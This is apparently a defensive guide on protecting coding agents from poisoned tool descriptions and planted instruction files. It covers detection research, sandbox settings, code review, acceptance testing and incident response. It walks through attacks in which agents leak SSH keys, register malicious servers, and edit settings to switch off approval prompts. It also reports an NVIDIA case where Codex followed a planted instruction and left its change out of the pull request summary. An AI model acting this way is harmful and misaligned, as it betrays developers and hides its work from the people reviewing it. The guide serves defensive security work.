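Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, try to stop a poisoned description from influencing calls to other tools. Their system, Tool-Guard, keeps two lists of tools. The "influenced" list starts empty and the other list contains every tool. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It asks the model for the next action twice, each time showing only the descriptions from one list. The model may answer that no tool is suitable.
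2. It takes the proposed call. If both answers contain one, it picks by a fixed rule or at random. If neither does, the task ends.
3. Before running the call, it asks a model whether the tool fits the user's task and the steps so far.
4. It also asks whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results.
5. If the call passes both checks, the system runs it. If not, it moves the tool to the influenced list and plans again, with at most three attempts for the same call.

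The tool moved to the influenced list is usually the one the attack tries to misuse. For example, if a poisoned weather tool makes the agent propose a bank transfer, the transfer tool goes on the list. The agent can still use it for a payment the user wants, but now plans that payment without seeing the weather tool's description.

The researchers tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They poisoned about 40% of the tools:

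| Model | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 54.6% → 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% → 1.0% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 59.8% → 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 78.4% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% → 0.0% | 60.8% → 62.9% | 27.8% → 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 69.1% | 72.2% → 67.0% |

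Attacks succeeded in two of the 97 tasks (2.1%). Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

The two checks provide most of the protection. With GPT-4o, the checks alone also held the attack success rate to 2.1%, but the agent completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks. Splitting the tools raised task completion to 72.2%. The checks sometimes reject legitimate tasks that resemble attacks, such as summarising an article from a channel and sending it to a colleague.

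None of the tasks involved coding, and the models are old. The published design also has two weak points. The appendix prints a planning prompt that shows the model both lists in a single request and tells it not to mix them, which would leave the poisoned text in view. Anyone adopting the method would need to check that their version makes two separate requests. The first check also reads the description of the tool it is judging. That is harmless when the tool is legitimate, but in Log-To-Leak the agent calls the attacker's own tool. The second check might pass that call too, because every argument comes from the user's request or an earlier result. Shi and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

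Tool-Guard doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the maker of a client or framework, or a company that builds its own agent, could add it around any commercial model. A developer who uses a finished client would have to wait for its maker to add it.

### Inspecting the model's attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, look inside the model instead. As a language model writes each token, it gives numerical weights, called attention, to the earlier tokens it draws on. MindGuard uses these weights to estimate which part of the context led to a tool call:

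1. It divides the context into the user's request, each tool's definition and each earlier result. It also separates the call into the tool's name and its arguments.
2. It combines the attention from the model's layers and discards tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning.
3. For each part of the context, it squares the remaining weights and adds them up. Squaring keeps thousands of tiny weights from adding up to a false signal.
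4. For every tool that the model is not calling, it computes a ratio:

influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

A ratio above a chosen threshold blocks the call and identifies the suspect tool. Suppose the agent calls a file reader, and the influences are 0.2 for the request, 0.3 for the file reader and 0.6 for a calculator that it isn't calling. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. In an ordinary call the calculator's influence might be 0.05 and the other two might add up to 0.9, for a ratio of about 0.06. (These values are invented.)

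The researchers tested the check using attacks from MCPTox on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, a threshold of 0.5 caught 97.1% of the hijacked calls and wrongly flagged 1.5% of calls in clean sessions. A threshold of 0.9 caught 91.2% and flagged no calls in clean sessions. That model made only 68 hijacked calls, so the percentages are rough. The check added less than a second. The study didn't measure completed tasks, so the false alarms are the only evidence of how the check affects useful work.

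MindGuard assumes that only the request and the called tool should influence a call, but some legitimate servers use one tool's description to direct the model to another, which could raise the false-alarm rate. The researchers also don't guarantee that MindGuard will catch an attacker who learns to keep the model's attention to a malicious description low. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the published tests contain no attacks that unfold over several calls.

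The design excludes calls to the attacker's own tools, on the assumption that ordinary permissions will catch them. However, in the Cursor test of Log-To-Leak, the client made such a call automatically.

MindGuard needs to read the model's attention, so only someone who runs the model can add it. This could be a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or an organisation that hosts an open model itself. A developer who uses a model through an API can't add MindGuard.

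### The NSA's advice and current clients

The controls that developers can use today match the NSA's guidance of May 2026 fairly well, but the clients' built-in versions are narrower:

| NSA recommendation | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Confine each tool with operating-system controls | Built-in sandbox for shell commands; a separate runtime can enclose MCP servers | Sandbox for commands the model generates |
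| Filter outgoing traffic by URL and access method | By domain, for sandboxed commands | Off by default; profiles can permit domains |
| Deny access that a tool doesn't need | Separate rules for commands and file tools | Profiles can make files unreadable |

OpenAI's documentation says Codex keeps network access off until the developer turns it on, which is the safer default. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. VS Code's sandbox leaves outgoing connections open, so a user who wants the NSA's filter also has to add network rules. Cursor's automatic logging call is a reason to check which MCP tools Cursor may run without asking, even if it limits shell commands.

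The NSA also wants a log of every tool call with its exact parameters. Such logs don't stop a leak, but they can show what data got out. OpenAI uses Codex's logs to investigate security alerts about the agent. An AI system examines the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any blocked connections, then passes its analysis to the security team.

The NSA also criticises clients that let an approved server change without requiring new approval. A sandbox that encloses the server limits what it can reach after such a change, but doesn't fix the missing approval step.

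### One attempted key theft

Suppose a developer on a laptop asks the agent to fix ENG-4521. One of the connected servers is a remote changelog service with a poisoned description. The description leads the agent to read the developer's SSH key and pass it to the changelog tool in a free-text argument. If that fails, the agent is to send the key by shell command. The table shows what each control would do by itself:

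| Control | Reading the key | Sending it to the changelog tool | Sending it by shell | Using the stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules for `~/.ssh`, as set above | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Claude Code's shell sandbox with default settings | No effect | No effect | Asks before a new domain | No effect |
| Network list around the whole agent | No effect | No effect, as the service is on the list | Stops it, unless the address is permitted | No effect |
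| SSH certificate that expires in an hour | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it after an hour |
| Confirmation with all arguments | Stops it if the developer objects | Stops it if the developer objects | Stops it if the developer objects | No effect |
| Session without the changelog server | Stops it, as the text never arrives | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Tool-Guard | Probably stops it | May miss it | Probably stops it | No effect |
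| MindGuard | Probably stops it | Outside its design | Probably stops it | No effect |

The entries for Tool-Guard and MindGuard are inferences from their designs. Both are most likely to prevent the leak when the agent tries to read the key, because nothing in the task requires reading it. Once the agent has read the key, Tool-Guard's second check would accept it as an argument, because that check accepts arguments that come from earlier results.

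The deny rules take a minute to set up and stop this theft at its first step, so they are the place to start. If the changelog server ran locally, the developer would also have to confine the server itself. If the attacker wanted the source code for ENG-4521 instead, deny rules would not work, because the agent has to read that code to fix the bug. The developer would then have to leave the changelog server out of the session or read the call's arguments before approving it.

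## Finding hidden changes to code and settings

The controls that stop leaks do little to protect the code. A developer can block an agent from reading SSH keys but not from editing source files, because editing them is its job. If a poisoned tool description leads the agent to add a harmful line while fixing a bug, the agent uses the same file tool, folder and permission for both edits. The developer has to find the harmful line by reviewing the changes.

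Reading a project's changes in Git may not reveal every malicious edit. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of Prettier, a program that formats code. The default sandbox lets Codex edit the copy of Prettier installed in the project folder. Git is often set to ignore installed packages, so it may not list the edit. If an attacker gets Codex to add malicious code to Prettier, and the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save runs that code outside the sandbox.

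### Where harmful edits go and when they take effect

| Place | Example of a harmful edit | When it takes effect | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | A weaker login check | When someone runs or deploys the program | Everyone who uses the program |
| Dependencies | A new package, or a changed copy of an installed one | At installation or the next use | Every build that includes the package |
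| Build and deployment scripts | An extra command | At the next build, perhaps on a CI runner | Every later build |
| Tests | A deleted check | At the next test run | Any flaw the check would have caught |
| Instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` | A rule that relaxes the project's restrictions | Usually when the agent next starts in the folder | Every later session in that project |
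| Client settings | Approval prompts switched off | At once or at the next start, depending on the setting | One project or the whole computer |
| Server registrations | A new entry in the launch configuration | Usually when the client next starts | Every later session that loads the entry |

A harmful edit to application code does nothing until someone runs the code, which leaves time for review. The edits in the last three rows are more urgent because they change the agent itself and remain after the session ends.

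*Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) points out that agents load instruction files before they start work and treat them as trusted. Teams often use these files to restrict the agent, but an agent that can edit the project can usually edit the restrictions too. In *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through GitHub issues, 84.7% of attacks succeeded in the category that includes rewriting `AGENTS.md`, compared with 79% overall. One such edit can make later attacks easier. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile text already in an agent's memory or instruction files succeeded where text from outside failed.

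Harmful edits to project files can also spread to colleagues. Datadog Security Labs' *Before The First Prompt* (2026) describes project code that runs after a developer trusts a folder but before they type a request. VS Code reads a file called `tasks.json` when someone opens a folder, and Google Cloud analysed a malicious version that led to a stranger's code being downloaded and run. In 2025, Check Point Research found that a project's `.env` file could point Codex to a settings folder inside the project, and Codex then started the servers registered there. A reviewer who reads only source code would miss all of these.

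### Settings that widened the agent's powers

Two flaws from 2025 show how attackers can exploit an agent's ability to edit settings files. In CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a hostile message in a connected service such as Slack could lead Cursor's agent to register a new server, whose command Cursor then ran. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9. The other flaw (CVE-2025-53773) let GitHub Copilot's agent edit a VS Code settings file so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. Liu and colleagues describe the same kind of attack on Copilot but list it as CVE-2025-62222.

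Both agents could edit project files freely but were supposed to ask before running commands. They could get around that restriction by editing a settings file.

### The planted file in the Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 combined a planted instruction file with a new server registration. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the company's monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file there without the user clicking anything. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that nobody knows whether this file arrived that way.

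The entry point was a file, not tool metadata. The case matters here because of the registration step, which a poisoned tool description could also ask for. The attack on Codex worked like this:

1. The developer starts Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task. Codex reads `AGENTS.md` first, provided it trusts the folder.
2. Codex adds a server, described as project tools, to `~/.codex/config.toml`. This settings file applies to the whole computer.
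3. The command in the new entry installs the attacker's package.
4. Every later Codex session runs the command again, whichever project the developer opens.

In Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

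It is hard to tell how often the attack would work on a careful developer. OpenAI states that Codex asks for approval by default before it edits files outside the workspace, and Codex's settings file is outside the Downloads folder. Help Net Security doesn't report whether anyone approved the edit to that file in the tests. The planted file also contained an instruction to start a second Codex session with both approval prompts and the sandbox switched off.

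The researchers then tested Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. They wrote their own `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to change a project setting so that Claude Code would send its requests to their server instead of Anthropic's. Claude made the change in about half of the tests. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. When Claude Code next started in that folder, their server could take the place of the model and send commands for the agent to run.

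OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment, according to the news report *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*. Both companies advise developers to start agents in the project's own folder. OpenAI also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which normally include Downloads.

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, argues that neither company has anything to patch because the agents followed an instruction file as designed. That seems too generous to the companies, since a client could ask the developer to confirm every new server before running its command, however the entry got into the settings file. Cursor already does this for changed project entries.

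### The evidence for tool metadata

No published experiment appears to have measured how often poisoned tool metadata leads an agent to write insecure or unrequested source code. None of the four attacks that Huang and colleagues ran on seven clients tried to make an agent write such code, and Wang and colleagues scored the tool calls a model attempted, not the quality of its code. The evidence consists of demonstrations and tests that used entry points other than tool metadata.

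*MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for testing MCP security, includes attacks in which a tool's description contains instructions to edit settings files, such as the client's server list or `.bashrc`, whose commands run when a developer opens a terminal. Other attacks delete server configurations or disable harmless tools. These are the closest match to hidden code changes made through tool descriptions, but they change settings rather than application code.

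For source code, the closest evidence is the 2025 tests with poisoned rule files, in which agents usually wrote the harmful command into a source file. The rule files contained explicit instructions to write that command. It might be easier or harder to get an agent to introduce a subtle flaw, such as a missing permission check.

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how an agent can also hide its edit. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious library for a simple Go program. When Codex prepared the project, the library wrote an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the pull request summary. Codex had no internet access but followed both instructions, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed the delay.

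OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk a compromised library already poses. That is reasonable for a library, because its author can already run code on the machine. The argument would be weaker for a remote MCP server, whose operator can change the developer's code only through the agent.

### Reviewing what the agent changed

The review starts before the agent does, because some of the checks need a record of how things were.

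**1. Protect the files that the task doesn't need.** Codex's default sandbox keeps the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. For the last two, OpenAI specifies that the protection applies if the folder exists, so it is worth creating empty ones first. The list doesn't include `AGENTS.md` or build scripts. A permission profile can make them read-only, but the agent then can't do tasks that involve them. Administrators can also exclude Codex's unrestricted mode, as OpenAI does for its own staff:

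```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

This rule should also block a second session without a sandbox, like the one in the Downloads attack.

**2. Start from a clean commit.** OpenAI recommends using a separate branch with no uncommitted changes, so that any new changes come from the agent. The developer should record the starting commit's hash somewhere the agent can't edit, because the agent may commit its own changes, and a comparison with the latest commit would then miss them.

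**3. Compare the changed files with the request.** If the starting commit was `4f2a9c1`, two commands give the list:

```
git diff --stat 4f2a9c1
git status --short --untracked-files=all
```

A developer can find the files an agent changed by comparing the repository with its state before the agent started. The comparison should list changes to files that Git already tracks, including changes the agent has committed, and new files that Git doesn't track yet. The developer should be able to say why the task required each file on the list, and then read the changes in each one. If the agent could write to the `.git` folder, it is safer to make this comparison from a separate copy of the repository, because Git's settings affect what it reports.

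**4. Inspect files outside the repository.** Git won't show a new server in the home folder. The simplest check is to save a copy of each settings file beforehand and compare it afterwards:

```
diff ~/baseline/config.toml ~/.codex/config.toml
```

The saved copy must also be stored where the agent can't access it. In Codex's configuration file, the warning signs are an unfamiliar `[mcp_servers.…]` block and a changed `chatgpt_base_url`. For Claude Code, Forever Security advises checking the project's `.claude/settings.json` for an `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` or proxy that the developer didn't set, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Shell startup files, scheduled jobs and user accounts also need checking. In the 2025 rule-file tests, hijacked agents created accounts and scheduled jobs to keep the attacker's access. Deleting the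 hostile instruction file does not undo any of these changes.

**5. Dependencies.** There should be a reason for every new package and every changed version number or download address in the lockfile, which records the exact packages a project uses. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions. The developer can catch edits to installed packages, such as the one in the Prettier example, by deleting the packages and reinstalling them from the reviewed lockfile. Imported skills need the same scrutiny. Liu and colleagues cite a Snyk scan that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills.

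A second reviewer should read the original request and the full list of changes, not the agent's summary. They should start with build files, tests and settings, because people tend to skim these.

**7. Building in a fresh environment.** A new container with a fresh copy of the branch has none of the laptop's altered packages or settings. If the program builds or behaves differently there, something outside the repository is affecting it. Any harmful command in the branch will run in the container too, so the container should hold no credentials, and a successful build doesn't show that the code is safe.

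Steps 1 to 3 take a few minutes and suit small, everyday edits. The remaining steps make sense before a merge, or when the session included a new server or text from strangers.

### How well reviewers find planted changes

Automated review has a mixed record. Google Cloud's code-analysis tool correctly explained what the malicious `tasks.json` would do, but this is only one success, and there is no count of the files the tool missed.

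Codex's automatic reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Edits inside the project don't need approval, so the reviewer doesn't check them for flaws in the source code.

Code can also compromise the coding agent that reviews it. *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into Running It* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that researchers at the AI Now Institute built in July 2026 against Claude Code and Codex, both in modes where the agent approves most of its own commands. The researchers added a few files to a popular Python library and asked the agents to test its security. The agents followed a suggestion in the library's `README.md` and ran the attacker's program. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained hidden instructions, both models answered no.

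The same files worked on Claude Opus 4.8, which had resisted nearly all of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks. In some runs, the newer models noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The researchers showed that the attack can work, but not how often it does. That is still a good reason to give a reviewing agent read-only access and no way to run commands. Its report can help a person decide what to read first, but a clean report is weak evidence that the code is safe.

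None of these cases tested human reviewers. People have one clear advantage over a scanner because they know what they asked for. An extra build command is much easier to spot in a change of four files than in one of 90, so giving the agent small tasks is a security measure as well as good practice.

### A one-line fix and an extra build command

Suppose ticket ENG-4521 reports that invoices show the wrong month. JavaScript counts months from zero, and the program forgets to add one. The developer asks the agent to fix this and gets a correct answer: the invoices are right and all tests pass. The two Git commands together show four files:

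| File | Change | Does the ticket require it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/dates.js` | Adds one to the month | Yes | Keep |
| `test/dates.test.js` | Adds a test for December | No, but it checks the fix | Keep after reading it |
| `package.json` | Changes the build command | No | Undo |
| `tools/prepare.js` | New file | No | Read without running it, then remove |

The change to `package.json` is a single line:

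```diff
-    "build": "vite build"
+    "build": "node tools/prepare.js && vite build"
```

The name `prepare.js` sounds routine, and the normal build still runs after it. The tests passed because they never run the build command. The CI runner might be the first machine to run that command, and it may hold the token for publishing the program.

The first Git command would have shown the edit to `package.json` but not the new script, because Git wasn't tracking it. A developer who looked only at that list might have mistaken `prepare.js` for an existing part of the project.

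The extra command doesn't prove that someone attacked the agent, since agents sometimes make unrequested changes on their own. Either way, the developer can leave it out, because a month calculation doesn't need a new build step. If the script proves useful, the developer can add it later in a separately reviewed change.

Before removing the script, the developer saves copies of it and the session log. The log may show which tool description or ticket led to the edit. They then compare the settings files in their home folder with the saved copies, because the same text may also have contained an instruction to add a new server. Finally, they build the remaining two changes in a fresh container and send them to a colleague.

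## Testing the set-up and responding to a suspected compromise

A deny rule with a typo in its path does not protect the intended files, and the developer may not notice until a key is stolen. An acceptance test can find such mistakes before the agent gets real credentials. The tester attacks their own set-up with a harmless imitation of tool poisoning and records how far the attack gets.

### A safe acceptance test

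Most of the method comes from Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents*, the guide to a maintained testing tool. Adapted to third-party tools, it has six steps:

1. Set up a disposable virtual machine with the same client, model, settings and permission rules as the real set-up. The agent needs one real credential, its login for the model, so use a separate key with a low spending limit.
2. Plant fake credentials in the places on the inventory, such as the SSH folder and the environment variables. Use a different value for each place and each run, so that a leaked value shows where and when the agent picked it up.
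3. Run a monitored address on a second machine that you own. Send it one request by hand to confirm that it records visits, then empty its log. Outside the virtual machine, block all traffic except to this address, the model and any test accounts.
4. Connect the usual servers through test accounts, and register a local test server next to them. Its description contains an instruction to send a fake credential to the monitored address.
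5. Give the agent ordinary coding tasks in a sample project, such as the month bug in ENG-4521, without any reminder to be careful.
6. Start each run with a new session and a fresh copy of the project. Record hashes of the tests, build files and client settings beforehand and compare them afterwards.

Promptfoo's *MCP Security Testing Guide* shows how to connect an agent to a legitimate server and a ready-made hostile one at the same time. The example configuration downloads the newest version of the hostile server, so it is safer to read the code and pin the version before running it.

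Promptfoo can also generate tasks, but many ask for something unsafe, such as reading a neighbouring project. Those tasks test how the agent handles a risky request from its user, whereas a test of tool poisoning needs harmless requests. The generator runs on Promptfoo's servers, which is a reason to leave confidential details out of the project description. Because Promptfoo is also part of OpenAI's security line-up, a tester comparing Codex with a rival should rely more on fake credentials and file hashes than on a grading model's output.

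### What to record

A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" hides which control worked. Six outcomes need separate entries:

| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The hostile text reached the model | A record of the model's input |
| The agent attempted a call | The call in the model's output |
| The call ran | The test server's log or the command's output |
| Data left | A fake credential in the log of the monitored address or the test server |
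| A file changed | The hashes from before and after |
| The client warned the user | Notes from a person at the keyboard |

If the text never reached the model, the test run doesn't show that the model resists it. This can easily happen in a client that loads descriptions only on demand, as Claude Code does by default. If the agent attempted a call that didn't run, the model failed to resist the text and another control blocked the call.

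Promptfoo's guide also distinguishes an agent that leaks a protected file from one that only offers to include it in its report, which still deserves a closer look. The guide's example configuration turns off Codex's approval prompts, so unattended runs can't show whether the client would have warned anyone. Testing that takes a few runs with the normal prompts on and a person present.

When a run fails, the fix depends on the cause. If the model took a harmful action that the settings were meant to allow, most developers can only change the model or remove a permission. If the agent reached something that the sandbox should have hidden, the sandbox needs fixing. Sometimes the logs lack the detail to show the cause, or a fake credential from an earlier run has contaminated a later one. Promptfoo advises repeating a contaminated run in a fresh workspace before attributing the failure to the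 model.

The tester also needs to run the same tasks with a clean description on the test server. Suppose the agent completes 36 of 40 tasks without the new controls and 30 with them, and the client raises five warnings. Because the description is clean, all five warnings are false alarms, and the agent completes six fewer tasks with the controls on. A team that skips this comparison may choose settings so strict that developers soon turn them off.

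### How little a clean result proves

Suppose the tester runs one attack 60 times and sees no leak. If p is the true leak rate and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the test is compatible with a leak rate of almost 5%. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time would go unseen in all 60 runs with probability 0.98^60, or about 30%. More runs help, but slowly:

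| Runs without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Chance of missing a 2% attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 82% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

These figures hold only if one run doesn't influence the next, which is another reason to use a fresh session and a fresh copy of the project for each run. They also apply only to the attack and tasks tested.

A tester who repeats one attack learns little about whether others would work. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole test, most verdicts stayed the same, but success rates differed widely between types of attack. A tester who used only their hidden-Unicode attack, which never worked, would not have discovered that the attack that steers argument values worked about half the time.

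Spreading 60 runs over, say, 12 different attacks is better than repeating one attack 60 times. The tests should put hostile text in tool descriptions, parameter explanations and tool results. With only five runs per attack, however, an attack could still have a leak rate of up to 45% even if all five runs were clean. Extra runs are most useful for attacks in which the agent attempted a call and another control stopped it.

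The tests need to be run again whenever there is a new model, client version, server or permission, or a changed tool definition. Promptfoo's example runs its tests on every code change, but that would miss an update the provider makes to a model under the same name. A scheduled run, perhaps once a month, covers this for model names that carry no date.

### Logs for reconstructing an incident

The NSA found that many MCP implementations log nothing or only minimal operating data. After a suspected attack, an investigator needs the following:

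| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The exact metadata delivered to the model, and its hash | Was the description hostile, and when did it change? |
| The approval, with the person or rule behind it | Did anyone agree to this version? |
| Every call with all its arguments | What did the agent try to do, and with which data? |
| Every result | Did the hostile text arrive this way? |
| File changes, including settings | What needs undoing? |
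| Network connections, by program | Where could data have gone? |

Each entry also needs a time, a session number and the versions of the model, client and server. To save space, the client can store each definition once and then log only its hash. The network record matters most for a local server whose code steals data without a tool call.

One log is rarely enough. Shaikh and Montaruli had to combine the agents' transcripts with the hostile server's log, because several frameworks replaced tool names in the transcripts with hashes. In 13 of their 2,113 successful attacks, the only evidence was a request at the monitored address. The logs should also go immediately to another machine, where a hijacked agent can't edit them. The US standards institute NIST recommends constantly transferring log data to a small number of log servers (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response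 Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*).

A complete log creates a new risk. If the agent passes an SSH key to a tool, a log with exact arguments now contains the key too. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* recommends keeping records "redacted but structurally complete", so that a reader can still see which command ran and whether a planted value appeared. For example:

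```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z",
  "session": "s-118",
  "server": "changelog",
  "tool": "add_entry",
  "definition_sha256": "b40d…",
  "approval": "allowed by rule 3",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Fix invoice month",
    "notes": "[SSH private key, id 5f2c]"
  }
}
```

The logging program can compute the identifier `5f2c` with a keyed hash, which depends on a separate secret. The same redacted key then gets the same identifier throughout the log, so an investigator can trace it without seeing the key itself. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, especially encoded ones. If a team keeps full arguments at all, they belong in an encrypted store with few readers and a short retention period.

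### Why uninstalling the server is not enough

Removing a server stops future calls to it, but it may already have done damage elsewhere. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that imitated the official Postgres MCP server. Its code ran during installation and sent out data, including the machine's name, before any model could read a tool description.

Malware can also leave parts of itself outside the package. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* analyses a worm that spread through npm in May 2026 and added Claude Code hooks and VS Code tasks, which remain after the user uninstalls the package. The worm didn't depend on MCP, but many local MCP servers come from npm and install other packages from there.

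A remote server may have no local software to uninstall. Deleting its entry from the client doesn't necessarily revoke its access to a GitHub account, and its operator still has whatever the agent sent. Poisoned metadata may also have led the agent to change code or register another server.

### Responding in order

Responders should first disconnect the affected machine from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence. They should also pause any CI jobs that use the same server or credentials. They should not reopen the project in an editor or coding agent to inspect it. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes an August 2026 npm attack in which just opening an infected repository could start the malware.

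**2. Preserving evidence.** Responders should copy the logs, tool definitions, launch configurations, installed packages and changed files to separate storage, and record their hashes. Nelson and colleagues also recommend recording every action during the investigation and restricting access to those records. This can be urgent, since the August malware deleted its own traces after 24 hours.

**3. Credentials should be revoked and replaced from a clean machine.** An old key may still work after a new one is created. Tokens that can publish packages or push code come first, and the inventory helps find the rest. *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends replacing every secret that a compromised CI job received.

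Replacing credentials immediately after a compromise can trigger further damage. After the first wave of the worm, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) advised replacing all developer credentials immediately. But later versions of the worm ran a background program that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and in the May 2026 version the program deleted the user's home directory once the token failed. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes an incident at the company in which immediate revocation would have deleted a developer's home directory.

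Marinho therefore removes the malware before revoking anything. He also explains that an isolated machine is safe, because the program gets no reply and so cannot detect that the token has failed. So the owner can revoke the token sooner from a clean machine, provided every infected machine is offline and stays offline until someone erases it or removes the program. Any other machines that might be infected need checking first, but quickly, because the thief can use the token until it is revoked.

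**4. Removing persistent registrations.** Persistent registrations include server entries, hooks, editor tasks, plugins, instruction files and scheduled jobs. CISA's 2025 alert also lists unneeded GitHub and OAuth apps, webhooks and cached copies of bad packages. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave the attacker active on other machines, so the search should cover the machines of coworkers who used the same server or repository.

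If untrusted code ran, Marinho recommends rebuilding the machine, because a list of known traces of an attack may be incomplete. If a remote server supplied only hostile text and the logs show that the agent ran no commands for it, cleaning the settings may be enough. Without such logs, rebuilding is safer.

**5. Inspect commits and builds.** Check every commit, release and published package since the agent could first have read the hostile text. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) recommends reviewing CI logs and cloud audit records, and undoing unauthorised changes, especially those made by automated accounts. Cloud records can show whether someone used a stolen key elsewhere. Use reviewed code and a clean runner to rebuild any release from this period.

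**6. Notify those affected.** They may include colleagues, customers, the owners of exposed accounts and anyone who installed a compromised release. The registry and the client's maker also need to know about the server so they can protect others. After the fake email server was discovered, Postmark advised users to check their email logs, which could also help them identify whose messages had leaked. Nelson and colleagues note that notification duties depend on the law, sector and contracts involved. Some deadlines may begin at discovery, so a company should involve its legal team before the first five steps are finished.

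Before the agent gets its new credentials, the team should add a harmless copy of the attack to the acceptance test and rerun the test. Nelson and colleagues likewise recommend fixing the root cause and checking restored systems before they return to production. Restoring a backup that still contains the hostile server's registration would restart the incident.
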